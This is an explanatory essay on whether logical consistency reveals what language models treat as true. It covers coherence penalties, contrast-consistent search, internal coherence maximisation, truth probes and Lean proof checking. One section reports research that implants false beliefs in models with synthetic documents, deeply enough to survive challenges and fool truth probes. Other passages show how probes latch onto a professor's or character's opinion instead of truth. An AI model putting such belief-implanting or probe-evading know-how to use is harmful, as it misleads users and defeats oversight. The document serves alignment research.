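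The laws of probability are safer rules to enforce because they have no exceptions like the penguin. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, August 2026) proposed penalising a model by the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against its probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar used the same measure to test models, and it needs no answer key. Andrews also proposes similar penalties for inconsistent choices, such as those a model makes when dividing a budget among goods at different prices. But the paper reports no training experiments, and Andrews stresses that coherence alone is not enough for good behaviour.

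A month later, *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) reported experiments with a penalty of this kind and proved that a model that perfectly imitates contradictory authors can be exploited. Suppose half the authors assert a claim and half deny it, and the two groups write in different styles. A perfect imitator might give the claim a probability of 0.9 when a question sounds like a science book and 0.1 when it sounds like a rant. A bettor could use the rant style to buy a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 10 cents, sell it back in the science-book style for 90 cents, and keep 80 cents whether or not the claim is true. More text of the same kind wouldn't help, because ordinary pretraining never compares the model's answers in different contexts.

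Dragonevskiy's penalty makes that comparison. It rises if a model's probabilities for a claim and its negation don't add up to 1, or if the model gives a claim different probabilities when the question comes in another format, such as Russian instead of English. The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, with and without the penalty. With it, the median profit from betting on claims and their negations fell from 0.331 to 0.003 per unit staked. However, two of the four runs achieved this with probabilities that had little relation to the truth. Some were all close to 50%, while others were extreme but consistent with each other.

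Dragonevskiy then added a term that rewarded accurate probabilities for statements known to be true or false. In ten new runs, the profit fell from 0.282 to 0.0015, and eight runs met the standard for stability. The models got 85% of new factual questions right, compared with 83% for models trained without either addition and 55% before any of this training. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore came from training on known facts rather than from coherence.

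The results were less reliable at 7 billion parameters. The penalty again removed the contradictions between claims and their negations, but one of four runs collapsed and the results missed two of the other targets. Changing the strength of the penalties seemed to prevent the collapse, although Dragonevskiy tested this in only four more runs.

Dragonevskiy also tried making the original small model's answers coherent without any training, by changing its probabilities as little as necessary. Accuracy rose from 53% to 61% on pairs of a claim and its negation, but fell from 50% to 47% on pairs of differently worded versions of the same claim. Forcing two answers to agree can spread an error as easily as a correct answer, and Dragonevskiy notes that even a flat-earther's beliefs can be coherent.

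Researchers have shown that penalties for inconsistency work in small models, on short statements whose logical relations the researchers already know. Betz and Richardson's models also became more consistent by training on their own writing, without a penalty. The researchers in these studies have not tested the penalties on a leading model or on ordinary prose, where a program would first have to work out which statements are related. Andrews's penalties for inconsistent choices are still proposals, as is Dragonevskiy's idea of letting a model give a range of probabilities when it has no basis for a single number.

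### What it takes to settle a contradiction

None of these studies measured how often the texts alone can settle a contradiction. Semnani and colleagues regard the contradictions in Wikipedia as errors that editors should correct from the original sources, but they don't report how often editors needed those sources, and their figures allow only a rough estimate.

CLAIRE flagged 44 facts in the random sample as contradicted, but people rejected or could not confirm 21 of these contradictions. Many such conflicts disappear once a reader notices that the two passages concern different years or different people with the same name. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (Wei, Ehrhart and Troncy, 2026) likewise found that mismatches between Wikipedia and Wikidata, a related database, included changes over time and missing entries as well as true conflicts.

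The confirmed contradictions are harder to settle. Of the 331 in Semnani and colleagues' collection, about 13% came from different definitions or categories, and clarifying the terms might resolve some of those. In about 70%, the two passages gave different numbers or directly opposed each other, and the two statements alone usually don't show which is right. Most confirmed contradictions therefore probably need further evidence, which might come from elsewhere in Wikipedia.

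Sometimes another passage provides that evidence. The table that dates the Châtellerault title 23 years too early gives the year as 1492. The duke was born that year, so somebody probably copied the wrong date. An editor could guess this from Wikipedia alone and would need the original grant only to be certain. Wei and colleagues also conclude that text, tables and databases can be used to correct one another. But a third source helps only if its information wasn't copied from one of the first two.

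Other contradictions can't be resolved by reading more text. Someone preparing Alice's tax return has to ask her whether she and Bob are filing jointly. If two measurements disagree, someone may need to take a third. The university's conflicting rules about forms leave no fact to discover, so someone with the authority has to choose a form. In mathematics, a proof can settle the question without any new observation.

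A Wikipedia editor can check contradictory claims by following footnotes to the original sources. A language model is in a worse position because pretraining leaves it with no separate record of where it read each claim. Unless someone gives it the documents or a way to search for them, it can only compare the claims with whatever else it has learned.

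## Whether consistency inside a model identifies what is true

A model's answers can't show whether it believes them or has only learned to give them, so researchers have looked for beliefs in its internal states. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a method that would avoid both the mistakes a model copies from people and the errors its raters miss. Knowing what is true helps a model predict text, so training may have produced an internal feature that depends on whether a statement is true.

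Such a feature would have to be logically consistent. If it marks "cats are mammals" as true, it must mark "cats are not mammals" as false. Burns and colleagues thought that few other features would be consistent in this way. If they were right, a search for consistent features would need neither ratings nor an answer key, and might find what a model represents as true even where people would prefer a different answer.

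### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search, works as follows:

1. The researchers turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. The model reads both texts, and the researchers record its activations, the long list of numbers that makes up its internal state at the end of each.
3. They subtract the average state for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" state, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the effect of the word itself.
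4. A probe, which is a small formula, takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a state and converts it to a value between 0 and 1. This value is meant to be the probability that the text is true.
5. A program adjusts the weights to make two penalties as small as possible.

If the probe gives probability p₁ to the "Yes" text and p₂ to the "No" text, the penalties are

consistency loss = [p₁ − (1 − p₂)]²

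confidence loss = min(p₁, p₂)².

The first penalty is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. The total loss is the sum of both penalties, averaged over all questions. To answer a question, the researchers average p₁ and 1 − p₂ and take anything above 0.5 as a yes.

Suppose there are two questions, "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22 + 59 = 237?", and three possible probes.

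| Probe | Cats, "Yes" | Cats, "No" | Sum, "Yes" | Sum, "No" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Probe A's loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.05 on the question about cats and (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.1² = 0.05 on the sum. Probe A gets both answers right and has a much lower loss than probe B, which always rates both answers equally likely. But probe C has the same loss as A, even though its output implies that 22 + 59 is 237.

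Burns and colleagues tested the method on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, it answered 71.2% correctly, compared with 67.2% when they asked the models directly and 83.7% for a probe fitted with the right answers. They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most of the models, but UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct. The method's accuracy on UnifiedQA stayed high, at 83.8% compared with 82.1% before. This suggests that the method tracked the model's knowledge more closely than the model's own answers did.

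The method did use the answer key for one choice. The loss is the same if every yes becomes a no, so the researchers tried both versions and reported the more accurate one. (They also describe a way to make this choice without an answer key, using statements joined by "and".)

### Why any yes-or-no feature can pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that probe C is an example of a general problem. Let h be any feature that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest. Take a probe that gives the "Yes" text a probability of h and the "No" text 1 − h. Then

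consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

because either h or 1 − h is zero. No loss can be lower than zero, so this probe is as good as any other, whatever h is.

For example, h could be 1 whenever a character called Alice would answer yes. If Alice thinks the earth is flat, she accepts "Is the earth flat? Yes" and rejects "Is the earth flat? No", so a probe for her beliefs has a loss of zero. So does a probe that accepts "Yes" when the question has an even number of letters and "No" otherwise. Ten questions allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets of answers, all with a loss of zero, and only one is entirely correct.

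The proof doesn't show that the search will find a bad feature. A weighted sum of a model's activations can't produce every possible set of answers, and some features are much easier to find than others. Burns has suggested that only a few features in a model would look like truth, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from tracking what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. Andreas's small network, which learned to recognise three types of author from their contradictory articles, supports their view.

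Farquhar and colleagues then tested what the search finds in practice, mainly with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to judge whether film reviews were favourable. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, the probe's accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. In many of the runs, the probe sorted the prompts perfectly by their final word.

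In a more realistic version, the prompt included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again chosen at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion but not whether the review was favourable. The researchers admit that the probes may only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the proposed answer.

Another experiment avoids this ambiguity because the prompt didn't give Alice's opinion of the text being classified. The task was to name the topic of a text. In the examples, Alice answered correctly unless the text was about a company, in which case she always gave a wrong answer because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting weights.

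The requirement of logical consistency may contribute little to the results of contrast-consistent search. Principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which data varies most, does not use consistency, yet it gave much the same answers when applied to the differences between "Yes" and "No" states. Both methods seem to find whatever feature is most prominent.

Probes fitted with the right answers worked well in all these experiments, so the information was there, and the results don't show that models lack an internal representation of truth. But consistency alone couldn't identify that information. Farquhar and colleagues expect that adding more logical requirements won't help much, since Alice's beliefs could meet those as well.

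### Searching for labels that predict one another

A team that included Burns later tried a different kind of requirement. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) describe internal coherence maximisation, which has a pretrained model label a set of claims as true or false without seeing any human labels. A good set of labels is one in which the model can predict each label from all the others. The score is

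score = α · Σ log P(label of claim i, given all the other labelled claims) − number of contradictions,

where α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. The rules for contradictions are simple. Two different answers to the same problem can't both be correct, and if answer A is better than B, then B isn't better than A.

There are too many possible sets of labels to try them all, so the program starts with about eight random labels. It then picks a claim, gives it the label the model finds most probable, repairs any contradictions this causes and recalculates the score. The program keeps the change if the score rises. If the score falls by d, it still keeps the change with probability e^(−d/T), which lets the search escape from a bad start. T starts at 10 and gradually decreases, so a change that lowers the score by 1 has a 90% chance of being kept at first, but only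 a 37% chance once T has reached 1.

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on software tests.

The four claims have 16 possible sets of true/false labels. Claims 1 and 2 can't both be true, and neither can 3 and 4. If we also assume that one claim in each pair is true, four sets remain. Claims 2 and 4 express the same idea of harmlessness, so a model given one labelled true will predict that the other is true as well. That leaves two sets, one with 2 and 4 true and one with 1 and 3 true. Both are consistent, but the model chooses the first because it fits the meaning of "harmless" that the model learned from human text.

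The researchers trained Llama 3.1 models on the labels from this search and compared them with models trained on human labels or on the official answers.

| Task | Internal coherence maximisation | Comparison labels | Contrast-consistent search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (official answers) | 67.0% |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% (official answers) | 63.0% |
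| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) | 53.0% |

The method beat human labels only in the last row, where the test counted whatever most of four human raters preferred as correct. This result shows that the method predicted people's approval better than labels from single raters did, but it is little evidence about whether the method identifies what is true.

A fourth task gives better evidence that the method can go beyond human judgement. The model was given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to pick the man's. Human judges were right about 60% of the time. The model trained on its own labels was right about 80% of the time, as was a model trained on the correct answers. Who wrote a post doesn't depend on what people think of it, so the model must have learned patterns that the judges missed.

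Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. They used the method to label 5,000 pairs of replies, trained a reward model on those labels, and trained the assistant on its rewards. A second assistant used a reward model trained on the high-quality human labels that Anthropic uses for its products. The two assistants scored about the same on average, with the first better on chat and safety and the second better on mathematics and code. Another reward model, from Claude 4 Opus, scored the assistants, so this comparison also measures something closer to approval than to truth. When the researchers tested the two reward models used in training, the one trained on human labels was better on average.

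The method can find only concepts that are already prominent in the model. When the researchers pretended to like only poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than guessing. Consistency also mattered less than the method's name suggests. Without the rules against contradictions, the search often reached equally good results, but it was more likely to fail by giving every claim the same label. Wen and colleagues credit most of the method's success to the requirement that labels predict one another.

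That requirement doesn't guarantee truth either. Alice's answers also predict one another, as do errors that all follow from one false rule. The method's own mistakes also seem to fit patterns the model already has. When the researchers made another set of labels with the same number of mistakes placed at random, the model learned less from it than from the method's labels.

### Harder tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests were too easy. They tested contrast-consistent search, principal component analysis and a variant of internal coherence maximisation that needs less compute, in which a model repeatedly relabels examples using its previous labels. They also tested "easy-to-hard" probes, which are fitted on easy questions with known answers (which of two numbers is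 larger) and applied to harder ones. They used the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and 70B models, with no further training.

One difficulty is that another feature may be more prominent than truth. The researchers gave the 8B model two solutions to each mathematical problem and added a remark that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. For most methods, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2, probably because these features are less prominent in the model than a professor's opinion.

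For real political statements, the prompt asked whether each one was factually correct. The labels from all but one type of method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

Another difficulty is that real data may contain few examples of one kind. Someone looking for malicious computer commands will mostly have harmless ones to learn from. The researchers trained the methods on sets in which 99% or 100% of the command sequences were safe. Only the easy-to-hard probe, which never used the lopsided data, had an AUROC above 0.75 (guessing gives 0.5). It scored 0.87 with the 70B model but only 0.67 with the 8B model. Lopsided data wasn't always harmful. On mathematical problems, contrast-consistent search did about as well or better when all the training solutions were wrong, which surprised the researchers, but it did much worse when all of them were right.

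The methods also had trouble with questions that have no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematical solutions with political claims, such as that the right to bear arms should count as a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions very high scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and political claims scores in between. The measure was

relative confidence = ½ · Var(scores on mathematics) / Var(scores on an equal mixture of both),

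where Var is the variance, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If correct solutions all score 1, incorrect ones all score −1 and political claims all score 0, the result is ½ · 1 / ½ = 100%. If half the political claims score 1 and half score −1, it is ½ · 1 / 1 = 50%. Every method scored below 60%, even though some were good at judging the mathematics. They were nearly as confident about politics as about arithmetic, or they separated the two kinds of text instead of separating truth from falsehood.

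The researchers tried two remedies, but neither worked reliably across all the tests. One fits a probe using both the consistency penalty and easy questions with known answers. The other combines the scores of 128 or 256 probes, in the hope that some of them track truth. With the political statements, only combining probes from principal component analysis stopped the labels from matching political leaning more closely than accuracy.

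The researchers could see these failures because they had an answer key. People would most want to use these methods on questions they can't answer themselves, and Canavan and colleagues warn that in those cases people might not notice that a probe had found a professor's opinion instead of the truth.

### Implanting a false belief

Even a perfect search would find only what the model treats as true, which developers can change. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) tested how far training can make a model treat a falsehood as genuine knowledge. For each false claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that assumed the claim was true, including news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

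The 24 false claims ranged from plausible news, such as a golfer rejecting a move to a rival league, to obvious falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law rather than an inverse square law. One claim was that cakes usually bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

Slocum and colleagues measured the depth of a belief in three ways. The first was whether the model used the claim in other tasks. A model trained on the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F also used that temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven, and the claim affected its estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. The second was whether the belief survived a challenge. Telling the models that they had been trained on something false and should reason from first principles reduced belief only slightly. Most of the false beliefs also survived a debate with another model that pointed out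 contradictions. Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, for example, noted that 350°F was common advice and still chose 450°F.

The third measure was whether the model's internal states for the false claim resembled its states for true claims. A probe fitted on ordinary true and false statements usually classified the implanted claim as true and the real fact as false. Any method that correctly identified this model's beliefs about cakes would therefore have given the wrong temperature.

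In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted probes specifically to separate the false claims from the true ones, and tested each probe on a subject it hadn't seen. The probes caught most of the false claims, but missed all those about events after the model's original training text ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the false claims, because the probes could have picked up quirks in the invented documents, such as more words that express surprise.

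The most obvious falsehoods were much less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to find the mistake in a text. Consistency may have helped the model recognise the error, since a false law of gravity conflicts with much of the rest of physics, while a false baking temperature conflicts with very little. But the training text also states the true law very often, so repetition could also explain the result.

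Simply telling the model a false claim in its prompt produced a shallower belief, which the model often abandoned when challenged. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B to take such claims more seriously. They put a statement of the assumed claim before each training document, so that the model would learn to treat any claim in that position as true. They then tested it on new false claims and measured how often it acted on a claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the original model did this 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on documents about 100 claims and 86% after training on documents about 10,000.

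To look for hidden disbelief, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which translates a model's internal states into the words they make more likely. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" came up while the model answered. In the original model, these words came up much more when it read a false claim. After training, they came up no more for a false claim in the marked position than for a true one. The trained model still gave up the claim more easily under pressure than a model trained on documents about that one claim, so a model can lack an internal signal of falsehood without firmly believing the claim.

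Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded the model for not attributing claims to the prompt. This raised its scores further, but they warn that this reward trains the model directly on their main measure of belief, so high scores are harder to trust.

### Internal traces of falsehood and contradiction

Probes fitted with known answers also have limits. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that probes fitted on one set of questions were little better than guessing on others, with AUROC from 0.39 to 0.66. Fitting them on several sets at once raised this to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least 1 billion parameters. Changing a model's state along the direction the researchers found also changed how often it gave false answers, by 9 percentage points in one model, so the direction affects what the model writes. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) cites work by Bürger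 and colleagues, who found that probes fitted on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and that two dimensions represent truth better than one. This is a problem for the original hope, which assumed that a single direction would treat a statement and its negation as opposites.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that a model's internal directions for truth were reliable mainly when the model only had to recall a fact, and failed when it had to work out and store intermediate results to judge a statement. Judging "Madrid is the capital of Spain" requires only recall, while following a chain of premises takes several steps. Probes that use these directions may therefore work worst on logical knowledge, where the model has to derive whether a statement is true.

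A false statement such as "whales are fish" can still describe something imaginable, but a contradiction can't. Lepori (2026) asks how models tell sentences about the real world from hypothetical or inconceivable ones. According to Brown University's *Do AI language models 'understand' the real world?* (2026), the researchers compared the internal states that GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and other open models produced for pairs of sentences from different categories, such as one commonplace and one improbable, or one improbable and one impossible. The university reports that the models understand the real world on a basic level.

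Lee (2026), in *When Language Describes the Impossible*, looked for traces of contradiction itself in one small model, Gemma 3 4B. The test used 85 statements based on 17 cases, such as a square circle and the sentence "This sentence is false." The model had to classify each statement as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It was right 55% of the time and called 58 of the 85 statements paradoxical, including half of the plain contradictions.

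The model's internal states contained more information than these answers suggest. A probe told coherent statements from the rest with 79% balanced accuracy on cases it hadn't seen, where guessing would give 50%. Using only the statement's length gave 54%, and using only its words or letters gave at most 52%.

The experiment is very small, and Lee calls it exploratory. Lee wrote all the coherent statements as controls, so the probe may have picked up some other difference between them and the rest. The test also had no category for statements that are false but possible, so it can't show whether falsehood and contradiction leave separate traces. Unlike Bertolazzi and colleagues, Lee didn't test whether changing the internal state changes the model's judgement, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe found.

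## Proof checking as a test that no one's approval can change

A false belief can be consistent with a model's other beliefs, so a test of truth has to come from outside the model. In mathematics, a proof checker can provide this test for any statement written in a formal language. Most of the recent AI results in this area use a checker called Lean.

### How a proof checker works

Lean needs a formal statement and a proof term, which is an expression that builds a proof of the statement out of simpler proofs. Take the claim that "p and q" implies "q and p". In Lean it looks like this:

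`theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := And.intro h.right h.left`

Everything before ":=" is the statement. It introduces two claims, p and q, assumes a proof of "p and q" named h, and gives "q and p" as the claim to prove (∧ means "and"). The proof term after ":=" uses the rule And.intro, which takes proofs of two claims and returns a proof of both joined by "and", in the order given. Lean works out what each part of the term proves.

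| Part of the term | What it proves |
|---|---|
| h | p and q (assumed) |
| h.right | q |
| h.left | p |
| And.intro h.right h.left | q and p |

The last line matches the statement, so Lean accepts the proof. If the author had written "And.intro h.left h.right", the term would prove "p and q" again instead of the theorem. Lean would reject it no matter how many mathematicians vouched for the author, even though the theorem is true.

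Hardly anyone writes long proof terms by hand. People use helper programs or AI models, which may search, guess or imitate older proofs. These don't have to be reliable, because a small part of Lean called the kernel checks the finished term. The kernel accepts three standard axioms without proof, including the axiom of choice, which lets a proof pick an object from any collection that isn't empty. If a proof adds another axiom or skips a step, Lean can report it.

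A bug in the kernel could let a false proof through, and Lean has had such a bug, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. Programmers have therefore written other kernels for Lean in different programming languages. To pass several of them, a false proof would need to exploit a flaw in each.

### Using the verdict as a reward

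Training on checkable answers turns the checker's verdicts into rewards. In one common method, the model writes several proofs of the same statement, and each gets a reward of 1 if the checker accepts it and 0 if not. The training program then compares each reward with the group's average. If the checker accepts two proofs out of eight, the average is 0.25, so the accepted proofs are 0.75 above it and the others are 0.25 below. The program then makes the model more likely to write the accepted proofs and less likely to write the rejected ones.

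In preference training, a fallacy that 60% of raters liked could become the model's usual answer. With a proof checker, the fallacy would get no reward, and a clumsy but valid proof would get as much as an elegant one.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof showed in 2024 what this could achieve. A language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in many versions, and AlphaProof practised on them. Some translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove the resulting statements. At that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five human contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, bringing the combined score to 28 out of 42, enough for a silver medal. People had translated the competition problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took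 up to three days. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof generated variations and trained on those before returning to the original.

### Whether the training adds ability

Researchers disagree about whether such training gives a model new abilities or only brings out those it gained in pretraining. The way rewards are calculated gives some support to the second view. If the checker rejects all eight proofs, every proof gets the average score and the model learns nothing, so the training can only reinforce proofs that the model already finds sometimes.

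In 2025, a team at Tsinghua University led by Yang Yue tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability s on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance per attempt of solving each of two problems, and training raises the chance to 60% on one but lowers it to zero on the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 30% of the problems on average and the original model 2%. With 200 attempts per problem, the original model solves 98% on average and the trained model 50%. Yue's team found this kind of reversal on real tests. Models trained on checkable answers did better with few attempts, but the models they started from solved more problems with many. The team concluded that the training helped models solve problems in fewer attempts but didn't expand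 the set of problems they could solve.

A team at Nvidia reached the opposite conclusion the same year. They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, including logic puzzles. On some tasks the trained model did well even though the original had failed on every attempt. Success on easy problems might have raised the chance of solving harder ones from almost nothing to a few per cent, enough for rewards to improve the model on those too. But repeated failure doesn't prove that the original model had no chance of success, and both teams used models much weaker than current ones.

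The sceptical argument has a problem whether training adds new abilities or only draws out existing ones. Even in the second case, a proof that the model used to write 2% of the time becomes its usual answer because a checker accepted it. Choosing answers by their popularity among writers would have favoured the other 98%.

### Results that were in no training text

A model can't have copied a proof that nobody had written. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) reports that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics within six months. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with the help of internal Claude models.

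People checked these results in different ways, and experts expected some of the answers but not others. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about points in a plane. Nine points in a three-by-three grid with a spacing of 1 contain 12 pairs that are exactly 1 apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of such pairs among n points grows only slightly faster than n, as n raised to a power that approaches 1 as n increases. The model proved that for infinitely many n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. According to OpenAI, most people had believed for decades that no arrangement could do much better than a square grid.

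Live in the Future's *An AI Just Disproved a Conjecture That 80 Years of Mathematicians Couldn't* reports that nine mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Tim Gowers, verified that proof. They used human judgement, not a mechanical test, but they were checking whether each step followed, and they accepted a conclusion that most of their field had thought false.

The July counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture takes much less work to check. The conjecture dates from 1939 and concerns maps made of polynomials, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches area or volume near each point. In this example the determinant is 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) reverses the original. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map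 always reverses it. monkfrom.earth's *A Mathematician Used Claude Fable to Find a Counterexample* reports that an Anthropic mathematician working with the model Claude Fable found a map in three dimensions whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which cannot be reversed, because it sends three different points to the same place.

Anyone with algebra software can check the counterexample by calculating the determinant and substituting the three points, which is more reliable than asking a language model. When minimaxir (2026) asked a range of models about the counterexample, seven confirmed it, but five rejected it, arguing that the determinant wasn't constant. Mathematicians had also produced a series of faulty proofs that the conjecture was true.

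Multiplying two n-by-n matrices, or tables of numbers, in the schoolbook way takes about n³ operations. Volker Strassen found a method in 1969 that needs about n^2.81, and by 2024 others had brought the exponent down to about 2.371. The exponent can't go below 2, because the answer alone has n² entries, and many researchers expected 2 to be the limit. In November 2026, OpenAI released a proof by an internal model that the limit is exactly 9/4. For n = 10,000 and ignoring constant factors, a method at that limit needs about a billion operations, compared with a trillion for the schoolbook method and 100 million if the limit had been 2.

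*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the two halves of the proof. OpenAI had published the first half, a faster method, in October. Rafael Pass soon found an independent proof of it, other mathematicians extended it to every number system in which division is possible, and *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explained it for other specialists. The second half, in the November paper, showed that no method can be faster. It assumes that some method has an exponent below 9/4 and uses that method repeatedly to shrink networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the networks would be smaller than another part of the proof allows, which is a contradiction.

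OpenAI also released a Lean version. Maier had not seen any outside check of it by the end of November, but a few days later Go Check Yourself, a website that reruns formal proofs, published *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026). The site rebuilt nearly 258,000 lines of Lean code. Two separately written kernels accepted the result, and the proof used only the three standard axioms. Unlike the paper, the Lean version doesn't cover methods that use division, though Strassen proved in 1973 that division makes no difference to the exponent in infinite number systems. It also leaves out the paper's bound for tables of a particular size.

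The invariant subspace problem asks whether certain transformations always leave some part of a space in place. If a globe turns on its axis, every point on the axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace. In a complex space with finitely many dimensions, every linear transformation has an invariant line. The open question concerned Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space that is important in physics. It asked whether every linear transformation that stretches distances by at most some fixed factor has a closed invariant subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space. (A closed subspace contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its points.)

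On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that presents a transformation with no invariant subspace. Claude built it as the limit of transformations on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, then showed that assuming an invariant subspace leads to a contradiction. According to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a Spanish blog article, Claude adapted a construction it had read in an October result by OpenAI on an easier version of the problem. The proof therefore drew on existing text that did not contain its conclusion.

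Some published text claimed the reverse, that an invariant subspace always exists. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof in 2013, but others found a gap in their paper within days and they withdrew it. Two preprints from 2023 made the same claim, one of them by Per Enflo, who had earlier helped to show that an invariant subspace need not exist in a more general class of spaces. Opinion was therefore probably divided, and a model that relied on recent claims about Hilbert space would have leaned towards the wrong answer.

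Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) reports that three kernels accepted the Lean version of the proof. To test whether the checks could fail, the auditors also removed the word "closed" from the formal statement, which makes the claim false, and Lean no longer accepted the proof.

At least two of these four answers contradicted what most experts expected, which is hard to explain if a model's answers only reflect what people tend to say. A general tendency to contradict people doesn't explain it either, since counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade in djbinder's analysis of the 300 most-discussed problems. Human opinion may also have held one model back. Anthropic reports that Claude at first doubted its own result about the Riemann zeta function, possibly because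 its training text described open problems as hard and AI models as limited. Claude continued only after some encouraging prompts, so people's approval affected whether it finished the proof but could not make the proof valid.

The model can't have written the Lean code for the invariant subspace result by guessing blindly until the checker accepted something. The code has 3,753 lines. Even if each line had been a choice between just two options, there would have been 2³⁷⁵³ possible versions, or about 10¹¹³⁰, and no computer could try a noticeable fraction of them. The model must have had a very good sense of which steps would follow, so the logical knowledge wasn't all in the checker. The results don't show which stage of training gave it that sense.

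### Errors in proofs that people had accepted

Checkers can also expose mistakes in proofs that experts approved long ago. In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations in which any two combine to make another and each can be undone, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite groups break down into "simple" groups much as molecules break down into atoms. The classification of finite simple groups is a complete list of these simple groups, and its proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians.

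In October, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a complete Lean version of this proof. The company's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. They followed the original proof, and where a published argument didn't work, Lean rejected the translation. Most of the errors they found were minor. The most notable was in a published argument for a key step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes how they proved this step another way. Cook writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026) that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true.

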